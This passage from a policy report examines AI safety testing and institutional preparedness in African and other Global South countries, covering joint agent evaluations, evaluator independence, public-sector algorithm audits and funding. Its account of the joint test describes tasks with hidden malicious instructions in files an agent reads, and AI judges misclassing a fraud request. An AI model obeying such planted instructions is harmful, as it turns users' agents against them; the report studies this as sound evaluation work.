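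A country can benefit from Mythos or Astra without access to them, because a repair to shared software protects everyone who installs the repair. Poland's cyber agency used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers, which are common in Brazil and Indonesia, and the manufacturer issued fixes. OpenAI also spent $1.2 million looking for possible flaws in Linux and prepared repairs for 948 of them. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security in August. A Kenyan bank that runs Linux benefits from this work as much as a German bank does if it updates its machines promptly.

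Releasing a security patch can endanger people who don't install it. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, and AI makes this faster. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, because their owners either had not installed the patch or were using versions of Windows too old to receive it. An office with one technician and ten-year-old computers is likely to be vulnerable to similar attacks.

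Shared repairs also leave out local software. If a contractor in Lilongwe wrote the government's payroll system, no Glasswing partner will scan it. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that these companies could release their models without safeguards against misuse. An attacker could then scan the payroll system even if its owner never had.

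The ministry could follow India's example and use the best model on general sale. Anthropic found that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws Fable 5 had found in the Amazon researchers' test. However, Anthropic had an interest in this finding because it wanted the US government to lift its order, and the flaws were fairly simple. An open model on a rented machine would also let the ministry keep its code away from the model's developer. Either way, the ministry would need programmers to check the results and fix the flaws, which Anthropic says is now the slowest part of the work even for its own partners.

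## Independent testing of AI systems

A ministry that cannot test a foreign AI system it buys has to rely on test results from the developer or foreign institutes. Orembo blames this dependence for the shortage of evidence about deployment risks in Africa.

Governments rely on other countries' tests for many products. Most accept American or European safety certificates for airliners, and many buy medicines that the World Health Organization has vetted. Foreign certificates work for airliners because an airliner flies much the same over Kenya as over France. Some AI test results probably hold everywhere too, such as a British finding that a model can write malicious code. But a finding that a model gives safe medical advice in English may not hold in Hausa.

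### From the choice of harms to publication

In July 2025, nine members of the international network of AI safety institutes tested AI agents together. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests and shows how many decisions go into an evaluation before anyone sees a result.

The organisers first chose which harms to test for. Singapore led a test on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. Nobody tested, for instance, whether an AI agent might wrongly cut off a family's welfare payment.

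The fraud and leakage test had 156 tasks, mostly from public collections, in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. A third type was harmless but easy to get wrong, such as sending private information to one of two contacts with the same name. Kenya's team wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation. The institutes translated all the tasks and parts of the simulated software the agents used.

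An agent failed if it started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, or if it refused a harmless task. Without the second rule, an agent that refused almost everything would have scored very well.

Singapore ran the main tests on Moonshot, its own testing platform, using one large closed model and one smaller open-weight model. Two other AI models judged each transcript, and people from the participating institutes then scored the same transcripts. The AI and human judgements differed in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the AI judge and the language, and generally differed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the AI judges classed the request as harmless.

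On average, the closed model passed 46 per cent of the tasks and the open model 23 per cent. Both agents had few safeguards, so a finished product would probably do better. The published report doesn't name either model, because its purpose was to improve testing methods. A Kenyan bank choosing an agent can't use the scores, even though Kenyans helped produce them.

### Power, access, adequacy and independence

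An institute can contribute to any of these stages without controlling them. Adan and colleagues developed the PAAI framework (Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence) to describe the difference between contributing and controlling. They call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and continue them over time.

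Power over an AI test consists of design authority, which is control over its content and scoring, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the compute, data, funding and model access it needs. Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of design authority: setting the rules (framework authority) and supplying tasks, data or languages under someone else's rules (content authority). Kenya had content authority because it supplied ten fraud tasks.

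Access means the terms under which an evaluator gets testing resources: who is eligible, for how long, whether the provider can withdraw them, and whether the evaluator can run the models or only see their output. Adequacy covers technical quality and whether the test fits the place where people will use the system.

Independence depends largely on who holds the two kinds of power. An independent evaluator can choose what to test, publish the results, continue testing when a new model is released, and report unfavourable findings without losing access. Adan and colleagues record authorship credit separately, because an institute can be named on the cover of a report it could not have produced itself.

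The two kinds of authority combine in four ways.

| Configuration | Who holds design authority | Who holds infrastructure authority | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, or the evaluator in part | Outsiders | Fetal ultrasound study led from Barcelona |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Outsiders, or nobody | Masakhane's Uhura benchmark |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, wholly or in part | Sunbird AI's speech study |
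| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator, which runs the tests | The European Union's AI Office in the agent test |

In the ultrasound study, hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied scans from 120 patients. Researchers in Spain designed the model, ran it and analysed the results, and credited ten African co-authors with collecting images. The work needed only one ordinary graphics card, so the cost of hardware doesn't explain why the hospitals were left out of the design and analysis. Calling the study "extractive" may be harsh, since the model became highly accurate on African scans after the researchers adapted it using scans from a few local patients.

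Uhura consists of tests of science knowledge and truthfulness that Masakhane's researchers translated into six African languages. They ran models from OpenAI and Anthropic over APIs, with free credits from OpenAI, where several co-authors worked. The researchers chose the tests, but either company could have ended their access to its models.

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied how much recorded speech a model needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. It designed the study and trained, tested and published the models. A grant from the Hewlett Foundation paid for about 20 hours of GPU time, which would cost about $53 at Spheron's price of $2.65 an hour.

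The European Union's AI Office ran cybersecurity tests in the agent exercise but has no recorded role in designing them. None of the African projects ran tests without a recorded design role.

### What the twelve African projects show

Adan and colleagues looked for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and included 12 projects. Ten of these tested models or benchmarks, and the other two reviewed existing evaluations or studies. Three researchers coded every project separately and discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

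Four projects were extractive collaborations, five were cases of dependent innovation and three had constrained independence. Eight had an African evaluator whose independence could be rated on the same scale. Two were rated high, four partial, one minimal and one none. The evaluators often had to combine resources from several sources. IrokoBench, a benchmark covering 17 African languages, relied on five short-term sources of money, credits and model access. None of the access programmes the projects used offered long-term, automatically renewed access.

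Adan and colleagues' main conclusion is that evaluators with authority over design but not infrastructure never had more than partial independence. They concede that their definitions partly build in this link, but the definitions seem to guarantee it. Their codebook gives a "partial" rating to a team that controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure someone can withdraw, so a team without infrastructure authority could never rate high, whatever the projects were like.

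The two projects that rated high were Sunbird's and SAfriSenti, a South African collection of more than 115,000 tweets for measuring sentiment. Both teams worked with models they had trained or adapted themselves, and neither tested safety. The projects show that African teams can do good, independent work for little money, but provide almost no evidence about testing an imported closed model. The British institute would presumably also get only a partial rating for such a test, because it relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

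Some of the coding is debatable. Under the stated rule, free credits from a technology company count as partial infrastructure authority, and Lelapa AI, a South African company that used Microsoft credits, is coded as partial. But Uhura and AfroBench, another Masakhane benchmark, also used company credits and are coded as having no infrastructure authority. This difference may be justified, since Lelapa trained its own model and also had venture funding. All three projects rate partial for independence, so the infrastructure coding affects only whether they count as dependent innovation or constrained independence.

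The sample includes only projects with enough public documentation, and a report may leave out some of the work done. The study is good evidence that African evaluators often depend on resources others can withdraw, but it can't show how common each arrangement is across the continent.

### Kenya and the division of labour

Adan and colleagues also classified the roles of ten institutes in three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, a test in ten languages in February 2025 and the agent test. In the language test, Kenya's institute scored the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis. In the agent test, it also wrote its fraud tasks, built simulated tools for them and helped analyse the cybersecurity records. Kenya's role in designing the tests grew, but there is no record of it running a model in any of them.

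Some institutes may have run no models because of an ordinary division of work among specialists, since results are easier to compare if one institute runs all the models with the same settings. Much of the data supports this explanation. Only four of the ten institutes in the language test have recorded model runs: Singapore, Britain, Japan and Australia. Three of the nine in the agent test have none: Japan, Canada and Kenya. Across the two tests, seven of the nine cases in which an institute took part without a recorded run involve rich members. Canada, like Kenya, has no recorded runs in either test.

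Adan and colleagues accept that national income doesn't explain the division, and that one can't tell from documents whether Kenya or Canada chose its role. They still object that, of four institutes, Kenya's was the only one that helped design the agent test, without leading it, but ran no models. That is correct for the agent test, but in the language test France supplied a cybersecurity benchmark and also has no recorded runs.

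The testing that institutes can do on their own between joint tests probably matters more. Canada gave its institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, so it can test a model whenever it wants. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly reported dedicated compute.

Running a model also lets an institute question the testing method. France noticed that the AI judges had to identify each task's type, although the organisers already knew it, so it wrote a simpler prompt for the judges and tried it with a different model on its own machines. South Korea compared models of different sizes and found that larger ones were generally safer, though one did worse on fraud than its smaller version. Kenya could have checked in the same way whether its fraud tasks gave stable results.

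Cost is unlikely to have prevented Kenya from repeating the language test, since rerunning the Kiswahili part on rented GPUs would probably cost less than $100. A shortage of staff time or technical experience is a more likely obstacle, or the institute may have had other priorities. Adan and colleagues found no record of a right for Kenya to repeat the test, but Kenya doesn't need one because Vij and colleagues used two open-weight models and published the prompts and scoring measures through Moonshot, which is open-source. Permission matters more for the closed model in the agent test.

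Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and have its own model access and compute. They also recommend written terms that last several years, checks on AI judges in every language, and freedom for participants to publish separately and reuse the tools. Most of these measures would cost little. But letting each participant set its own scoring would make results harder to compare, so it might work best in a local test run alongside the common one.

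### Testing systems already in use

The joint tests examined general models in artificial settings. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counted independent tests of systems already in use, and found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in ten years. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Britain, by comparison, has 524 firms that sell services for checking AI. The paper was written for Eticas, which carries out such audits and would gain from more demand for them. The count may also have missed some audits, but probably not enough to close a gap of that size.

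One Eticas audit examined a Latin American government's system for predicting which children are at risk. The system scores 3.9 million children and flags the 5 per cent it rates most at risk. Its developers reported a score of 0.94, meaning that a child who later enters a protection programme away from the family gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen child who does not 94 per cent of the time. But only about three in 1,000 children enter such a programme, and the system catches 73 per cent of them. For every 1,000 children, it flags 50, of whom about two will be separated from their families, and misses about one other who will be. Some of the other 48 flagged children may also need help, but a social worker told only the 0.94 score would expect far fewer false alarms.

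Eticas also found that the developers had chosen to predict separation because it was the easiest outcome to predict, although many abused children never enter a programme. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government fixed any of the problems it found.

The Inter-American Development Bank published an audit it had commissioned of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient is getting worse. In data from one hospital, the system's predictions of death were right for 68 per cent of the men aged 18 to 39 whom it flagged, but for only 39 per cent of the women. It also missed a disproportionate share of the women in that age group who died. A hospital that knows this can watch its younger female patients more closely.

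In these cases a government or a development bank decided whether the public saw the results. Governments can also block a test, as Amnesty International found when it was unable to get access to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana. Courts can sometimes force access to a system. In 2022, experts appointed by a Buenos Aires court found that police had used a facial recognition system to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives it was meant for, and the system was ruled unconstitutional. Adan and colleagues count an evaluator funded by a charitable grant as controlling its own infrastructure. The unpublished audit suggests that the source of funding can still matter, although a commissioned report gives the funder more control than most grants do.

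Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are scarce more because of a lack of funding than a lack of capacity, since people acquire the skills once someone pays for the work. Brazil's national AI plan gives less than 0.5% of its $4.25 billion, or at most about $21 million, to oversight and governance. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of funding AI projects. Eticas found something worth fixing in each of thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and Asia, and the fixes were often cheap. For example, a Ugandan project for estimating coffee harvests could anonymise farmers' records before releasing its data.

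The development teams in those assessments cooperated willingly, but they had good reason to, because a German aid programme was backing their projects. A police force with a new camera system might be less cooperative. A funding condition would also need to require publication, or more audits would go unread.

### Institutes and networks in the South

Kenya joined the international network as a founding member in November 2024, according to the policy journal InterMedia. Yet in August 2025 Segun and colleagues wrote that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. One of the four Kenyans who worked on the joint tests co-authored that paper, but listed a different organisation, AI Action Lab, as her affiliation. Kenya may have had a role in the network, and people to fill it, before it had much of an institution. Kenya's known published testing work consists of its contributions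 to the joint reports.

In September 2026 Kenya signed an agreement with Anthropic that covers AI safety and evaluation, skills, health and education, according to KBC's *Kenya, Anthropic advance responsible AI collaboration*. The announcement included no funding, compute, tools or timetable, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*. If the agreement gives Kenya access to Anthropic's models, Kenya could run tests that it can't run now, but Anthropic would set the terms for testing its own models. Kenya is also preparing an AI safety declaration with countries including Australia and Britain, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative*.

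India's institute works through universities and other partners instead of a single laboratory. The government has funded projects on detecting deepfakes, measuring bias and finding security weaknesses in AI systems. These projects should produce useful tools, but it is unclear how much the institute has published about models already in use. No Indian institute took part in the joint tests, so other countries' institutes handled the testing in Hindi and Telugu.

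The Centre for Communication Governance's *Exploring AISIs for the Global South* compares AI safety institutes in eleven jurisdictions, including India, Brazil and Kenya. It concludes that new institutes may not be able to copy the older ones, because they have less money and face different risks, such as low digital literacy. It also warns about the recent shift in AI policy from safety towards innovation.

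Research groups launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The founders include Digital Futures Lab and a centre at IIT Madras in India, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa and ITS Rio in Brazil. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries were unlikely to have their own institutes soon and that civil society groups could fill part of the gap.

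The network announced five projects: tests in several languages, a classification of gender-related harms, guidance for government buyers, better evaluation methods, and tests of health information systems. At the launch these were still plans, with no results to judge. An example from Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation shows why health systems need testing. In some local languages, the phrase for "waters have broken" translates literally as "thrown away water", so a model might miss that a woman is in labour. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras noted that several AI safety networks were starting at once, and asked them to coordinate.

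Leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed in October 2025 to set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network. It is unclear whether the network has tested anything yet, but Singapore, a member, has led the joint tests and already has a working platform. In late 2024 it also organised an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries probed four models for cultural bias, and it published the results.

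No African country has comparable experience of running joint tests. Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured had taken any concrete action on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. They propose an African AI Safety Institute that would run tests in at least 25 African languages and have an early-warning system. Some governments are acting alone. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that Eswatini has launched a centre for AI standards, partly to reduce dependence on foreign assessments.

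### National or regional testing bodies

Orembo doubts that all 54 African countries could build their own testing institutes, and prefers a regional one under the African Union. The main obstacle to national institutes may be staffing rather than money. Suppose a small national laboratory employs five researchers at $1,000 a month each and spends $50,000 a year on compute. It would cost $110,000 a year, and 54 of them would cost about $5.9 million, a small sum compared with what African governments spend on surveillance. But they would need 270 people who can evaluate AI models, many of whom could earn far more elsewhere.

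A regional institute could bring together the few specialists its member countries have and test a model in Hausa once for Nigeria, Niger and Ghana. It would also have more influence with developers. Anthropic has little commercial reason to give Malawi early access to a model, but might find it harder to refuse a body that advised dozens of governments.

A shared regional body can take years to set up. The African Union adopted a treaty for an African Medicines Agency in 2019, but the agency got its first director-general only in 2025. In those six years, AI went from models that could barely write a coherent page to agents that could carry out long tasks by themselves. ASEAN could move faster if Singapore offered its testing platform to the other members, though they would depend on Singapore for it.

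A regional institute would also lack the power to investigate how AI systems are used in each country. It could find that a model gives bad medical advice in Chichewa, but it could not inspect a hospital in Lilongwe or make a ministry hand over its records. A national body could do both if parliament gave it the power. Both kinds of institution would be reluctant to test police cameras used by the governments that fund them, so universities, journalists and courts would still have to scrutinize some systems.

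The most practical arrangement is probably for countries to share computers and specialists, while each writes its own test tasks and inspects its own systems. But if the computers were in Nairobi and only Kenyans ran them, Malawi would depend on Kenya much as Kenya has depended on Singapore. Giving every member country its own account on the shared computers would cost very little, although Malawi would still need someone with the time and training to use it.

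## What institutional preparedness requires

If a shared laboratory found that a model gives dangerous medical advice in Chichewa, the finding would not protect patients until someone in Malawi had the authority to stop a hospital from using the model. Institutional preparedness is mostly this kind of authority, along with the staff, records and money to exercise it. Little of it is specific to AI.

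Suppose the social ministry of a small, poor country pays $15 a month to households that earn less than $40 a month. Each year 200,000 households apply and 120,000 qualify, but officials take months to decide. A foreign company offers software that estimates income from tax, vehicle and mobile-money records and decides each case in seconds. One applicant, a widow named Grace, earns about $25 a month from a vegetable plot. She is treasurer of a village savings group, so 20 neighbours each send $5 a month to her phone. The software counts that $100 as income and rejects her application.

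### From tender to refusal

Problems can start before the tender if no law specifies who may inspect or suspend a government's AI systems. The ministry that wants the software then also judges whether it is good enough, and the minister can ignore an auditor's doubts. The legal mandate has to cover ministries and the police as well as companies, though a government has the most reason to exclude its own agencies.

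The software needs every applicant's phone records, which also show who sends them money. Under a data protection law with an active regulator, the ministry would have to justify collecting the records, and Grace could see her file and correct it. Without that law and regulator, the supplier might keep the records for its other products, or the police might ask for them. Passing a law isn't enough. In Kenya, Worldcoin kept scanning irises after the data protection commissioner told it to stop.

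The tender requires "95 per cent accuracy", which still allows 10,000 mistakes in 200,000 decisions. All of them could be refusals of households that qualify, which would be one in 12 of those the grant is meant for. A competent buyer sets a separate limit on wrongful refusals and insists on the right to see and change the income formula. Otherwise the company can call the formula a trade secret, and the ministry can't tell Grace why it refused her.

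Checking the software before use would take little staff time and would keep the ministry from testing it on people who need the money. Two caseworkers, each reviewing 20 files a day, could compare the software's decisions with 1,000 earlier ones in 25 working days. About 600 of those households would have qualified, and the software would refuse roughly 50 of them. Anyone reading those 50 files would probably notice the treasurers. The earlier decisions contain mistakes too, so the caseworkers should choose households that an official has visited.

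Public agencies need a way for clerks to report suspected software errors, and a central register to collect those reports. Suppose an error affects 10,000 households and 2 per cent of them complain. Spread evenly over 50 district offices, those 200 complaints come to four per office, and each office may treat them as isolated cases. A central register would show what they have in common. Without it, the same error recurs the next year, and perhaps in the next country that buys the software.

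The ministry now also holds the income records of 200,000 households in one database, which criminals may lock and hold to ransom. A trained response team would isolate the system and restore a backup, while officials paid households from an offline copy of last month's list. A ministry with no response team and no offline copy would have to stop all payments. It would also need to be able to pay from an offline list if it switched the software off for making mistakes.

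To appeal, Grace has to travel for a day to the district capital. The bus costs $8, more than half a month's grant, and she doesn't know what she would have to disprove. She needs the reason for the refusal in her own language and someone nearby who can overturn the decision within weeks. Compensation matters partly because the ministry gains by not looking for mistakes unless it has to repay what it withheld. Each wrongful refusal saves it $180 a year, so 10,000 of them save $1.8 million.

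Institutional preparedness depends on retaining staff and sustaining funding. If only one engineer at a ministry understands the system and the supplier hires her, the ministry can no longer question the supplier's reports. If a two-year grant pays for the complaints register, the register may close while the software is still in use.

Something similar to Grace's case happened in the Indian state of Telangana, which matches government records to decide who qualifies for subsidised food. A 2024 investigation for Al Jazeera reported that the state had cancelled more than 1.8 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019. One woman's family lost its card because the software wrongly matched her husband, a rickshaw driver, with a car owner of a similar name. In 2022 the Supreme Court ordered officials to check the cancellations in person. They re-examined about 200,000 and found at least 15,000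 families that had qualified. The software did not cause every cancellation, and the court's order put some of them right, but by then families had gone years without subsidised food.

### Rules that assume strong courts

A small state might save time by copying a law from elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, classes software that decides who receives public benefits as high-risk, so suppliers must document its risks, officials must supervise it, and public bodies must assess its effect on people's rights.

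Orembo thinks such rules depend on conditions such as reliable electricity, formal jobs that leave records, and effective courts, regulators and journalists. In Grace's country the supplier would write the risk file and perhaps nobody would read it. The supervising official might be a clerk with 300 decisions to approve each day. The software itself depends on formal employment, because it estimates income from records that a market gardener doesn't produce. Orembo also warns that a transplanted rule can cause new harm. For example, the ministry might answer Grace's complaint by pointing out that the system is certified.

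A small, poor country has little commercial influence over a foreign company and, according to UNCTAD (2025), may lack the institutional capacity to regulate one. This problem is less serious for a welfare contract, because the state is the customer. It can withhold part of the payment until an independent check is complete, without going to court.

Such failures also happen in countries with strong institutions. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, mainly by assuming that they earned the same amount every fortnight. Legal aid lawyers, journalists and a Federal Court case forced the government to give up the method and refund what it had collected. People in most poor countries couldn't count on legal aid, the press and the courts all being able to do the same.

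A rule for a country with weak courts therefore has to work even if nobody sues. The ministry could let the software approve applications but not refuse them, so officials visit only the households the software would turn down. In the example, that leaves 90,000 visits instead of 200,000, and Grace gets a chance to explain the savings group. The ministry gives up some of the speed it paid for, and it still needs spot checks on approvals to catch fraud.

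### What the IMF's index measures

The best-known measure of preparedness comes from the International Monetary Fund, which describes its method in *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*. The index covers 174 economies and four dimensions. The IMF first puts each indicator on a scale from 0 to 1:

(country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

If internet use ranged from 10% to 100% of people, a country at 55% would score 0.5. The IMF averages the indicators within each dimension and then averages the four dimensions. The dimensions count equally but contain different numbers of indicators, so some indicators count far more than others. The last column below is calculated as if every listed entry had equal weight within its dimension.

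| Dimension | Entries | Examples | Share of the total score per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | Internet users, fixed telephone lines, postal reliability | 2.5% |
| Human capital and labour market policies | 11 | Schooling, science graduates, wage flexibility | 2.3% |
| Innovation and economic integration | 6 | Research spending, AI papers and patents, tariffs | 4.2% |
| Regulation and ethics | 2 | Adaptability of the law to digital business; government effectiveness, voice and accountability | 12.5% |

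The latest scores in the IMF's AI Preparedness Index use data as of 2023. According to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*, Singapore scored 0.80, Denmark 0.78, the United States 0.77, China 0.63, India 0.49, Sri Lanka 0.43 and Bangladesh 0.38. ICTworks, a blog about technology in development, gives averages of 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries. In December 2024 the IMF withdrew the overall scores of nine economies, including Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan, for lack of data, so some of the countries that probably need the most help have no score.

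Hardly any of this concerns safety, because the IMF set out to measure readiness to adopt AI. None of its indicators covers whether a country has an AI regulator, checks systems before use, collects incident reports or lets people appeal, so Grace's government could score highly on every indicator and still refuse her. The regulation dimension rests entirely on perceptions. One entry comes from a World Economic Forum survey that asked business executives how well the law adapts to digital business models. The IMF's note links to answers from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Executives might well give a country a high rating because its law places few limits on their companies.

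The IMF advises against using its index to rank countries, but people do. The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, by the economist Pierre Mandon, compares each country's score with the score predicted by the sophistication of its exports and research. It identifies 24 countries that score higher than predicted, and Rwanda is the only low-income country among them. In every income group, these countries stood out most on regulation and ethics. Mandon concludes that governments should start with governance instead of infrastructure, and points to the Responsible AI Offices and privacy laws of Rwanda and Ghana.

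The advice may be right, but the index can't show it. No indicator records whether a country has opened a Responsible AI Office, so the office could have raised the score only by improving general perceptions of government. Regulation is also more likely to stand out in this kind of comparison because its score averages two entries, and an average of two tends to vary more between countries than an average of ten. A good score offers little assurance about the state's own conduct, since Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, rates Rwanda "not free".

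### What African governments write and say about safety

Iluobe and Selvan studied 35 public statements from ten countries and the African Union, dated 2023 to 2026. They read these and the national strategies in full and labelled them by hand, because the collection was too small and varied for statistical software. They judged the strategies on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and how specific they were about enforcement and monitoring.

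All 13 national strategies placed a high emphasis on development. Attention to safety was high in two, medium-high in four, medium in one and low in six. Nine countries appear in both sets of documents, which allows a comparison.

| Country | Attention to safety in the strategy | Attention to safety in statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
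| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

In four of the nine countries, the strategy gives safety more attention than the public statements do, and only South Africa shows the reverse. The gap is widest in Ethiopia, where the strategy discusses risks at some length but leaders talk almost entirely about opportunity. This fits Iluobe and Selvan's own warning that strategies often promise more than governments can soon deliver. Speeches may be a better guide than strategies to what ministers will fund.

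The two researchers assigned the labels by judgement and report no measure of how often they agreed. They rated 12 of the 13 strategies "substantive" on institutional detail, so that label barely distinguishes one country from another. Their conclusion that structural risks receive "no attention at all" is too strong, because Kenya's strategy discusses data colonialism and the power of platforms, and their own definition of structural risk includes a few companies' hold over a country. Their finding that governments pay far more attention to proximate risks such as disinformation than to structural ones seems sound. Most African states have no AI strategy, so the sample leans towards the governments that take the subject most seriously.

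Iluobe and Selvan cite *Assessing the case for Africa-centric AI safety evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026), which Okolo co-authored, on the gap between words and capacity. They also cite it for the claim that safety tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African settings, where infrastructure, state capacity and languages differ. The Hausa clinical study supports the point about languages. Researchers have measured much less of how weak state capacity changes test results, though Grace's appeal suggests it could do so because the same error does more damage where nobody can correct it.

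### Is safety a luxury?

The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has argued that Africa should not be discussing AI while people lack electricity. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to AI safety. An oversight unit that paid ten staff $1,000 a month each and spent the same amount again on travel, legal advice and field visits would cost $240,000 a year. That money could instead employ 80 teachers at $250 a month, and a minister could reasonably prefer the teachers.

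Iluobe and Selvan reply that a government can't put safety off until it is richer, because the main risks, including disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, are already present. This answers the objection for proximate risks, but it works less well for the structural risks that they most want governments to address. They add, though, that dependence on foreign systems is already growing and will be hard to reverse. They also argue that optimistic rhetoric and lobbying by technology companies make safety and development look more opposed than they are. That may explain why ministers neglect safety, but it doesn't show that ministers are wrong to put teachers first.

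Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) make the economic case for preparedness in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*. In 2022, ransomware attacks on more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica cost the country about 2.4 per cent of a year's GDP, and AI is making such attacks easier. These attacks predate ChatGPT, however, and ordinary backups and software updates would have provided much of the defence, so the example supports spending on cybersecurity whether or not a country uses AI.

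Their other examples are less clear. They credit M-Pesa's success to the trust that its institutional backing and security created. But Kenya's central bank also helped by letting Safaricom start without a banking licence, so M-Pesa is at least as good an argument for light rules that protect customers' money. They also cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated, as a failure to consider local risks. Bataan stands near a volcano and a fault line, but allegations of bribery and the Chernobyl disaster also helped keep it closed, so it is perhaps a better warning about procurement than about safety engineering.

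The minister's comparison with teachers leaves out the cost of buying the welfare system. A government that can pay for an automated system can also pay to check it, and a government without one needs much less oversight. In the example, preventing 1,400 of the 10,000 wrongful refusals would return more money to poor households each year than is spent on the unit. The objection is much stronger against copying the most expensive institutions of rich countries. Malawi has little reason to build its own programme for testing whether frontier models can help make biological weapons. But it can't opt out of AI governance altogether, because fraudsters and foreign propagandists will use AI there whatever the government buys.

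### An order of steps for a small state

The sources disagree about where to begin. The IMF calls infrastructure and skills "foundational" and places regulation in a "second generation", and ICTworks praises this order as sensible for countries with little money. The World Bank article puts governance first. The IMF's order makes sense for a country that wants its businesses to use AI, since they can't without the internet. For safety, the World Bank's order is better, because a ministry can buy a harmful system long before most citizens have broadband.

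The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" (tier 0) to "AI developers" (tier 4). In 2024, 59 per cent of member states had no national AI strategy, and among the least developed countries the share was 84 per cent. To reach tier 1, the report recommends a strategy with a phased road map, a national AI centre, training, and a minimum of computing power, data and reusable models. A small state could combine this advice with the other sources' in the following order:

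1. Give one office legal responsibility for the government's AI systems and have it list those already in use. The World Bank article says that even a lean body will do.
2. Adopt a privacy law and pay for its enforcement, as the same article advises.
3. Before the next purchase that could cost someone a benefit or their liberty, settle the tender terms, the check before use and the appeal. This deals with Orembo's welfare system that offers no way to appeal.
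4. Have the national computer incident response team collect reports of AI failures too. Segun and colleagues note that Africa already has such teams.
5. Train officials and workers. Malaysia pays for part of its training through a levy on private companies.
6. Share the testing of models with neighbouring countries, as Orembo proposes.
7. Keep local computing power small and rent the rest, which the United Nations recommends for countries in the lowest tiers.

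The first four steps mostly require time from lawyers and officials. But a government can also look prepared with little effort by creating an office with a grand title. The World Bank article warns that Singapore's approach depends on decades of trust between government and industry, and advises countries to copy the reasoning behind an institution rather than its outward form. It also advises them to learn from similar countries. An official in Malawi will learn more from a Rwandan colleague's mistakes than from how Singapore organises its institutions.

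Short courses help with the third step. The United Nations describes a German programme of five modules in which officials draft purchasing guidelines and tools for assessing algorithms. It says that over 87 per cent of graduates have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. A country has only one such strategy and no single official implements it, so the figure is a poor measure of the course's effect. A better measure would be how many graduates later changed or stopped a purchase.

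### Paying for capacity

Private investors will rarely pay for any of this, since a complaints register earns nothing. The Secretary-General proposed a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help a group of the least prepared countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Governments and foundations would supply most of it through voluntary contributions. The United Nations report sets out several ways to raise more:

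- **Contributions from technology companies.** Large platforms would donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. To raise $3 billion in a year, they would have to apply this to between $6 trillion and $30 trillion of transactions. The report's precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, or about $130 million a year. Passengers had to pay that charge in the countries that adopted it, whereas a technology company could stop donating in a bad year.
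- **Bonds.** Donors would promise payments over 10 to 20 years, and a fund would borrow against the promises to spend the money at once. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, nearly doubled its funding in its first five years this way. The report suggests bonds for data centres, but donors would then still be paying for chips long after they had become obsolete. Training and legal institutions, which it also mentions, last longer.
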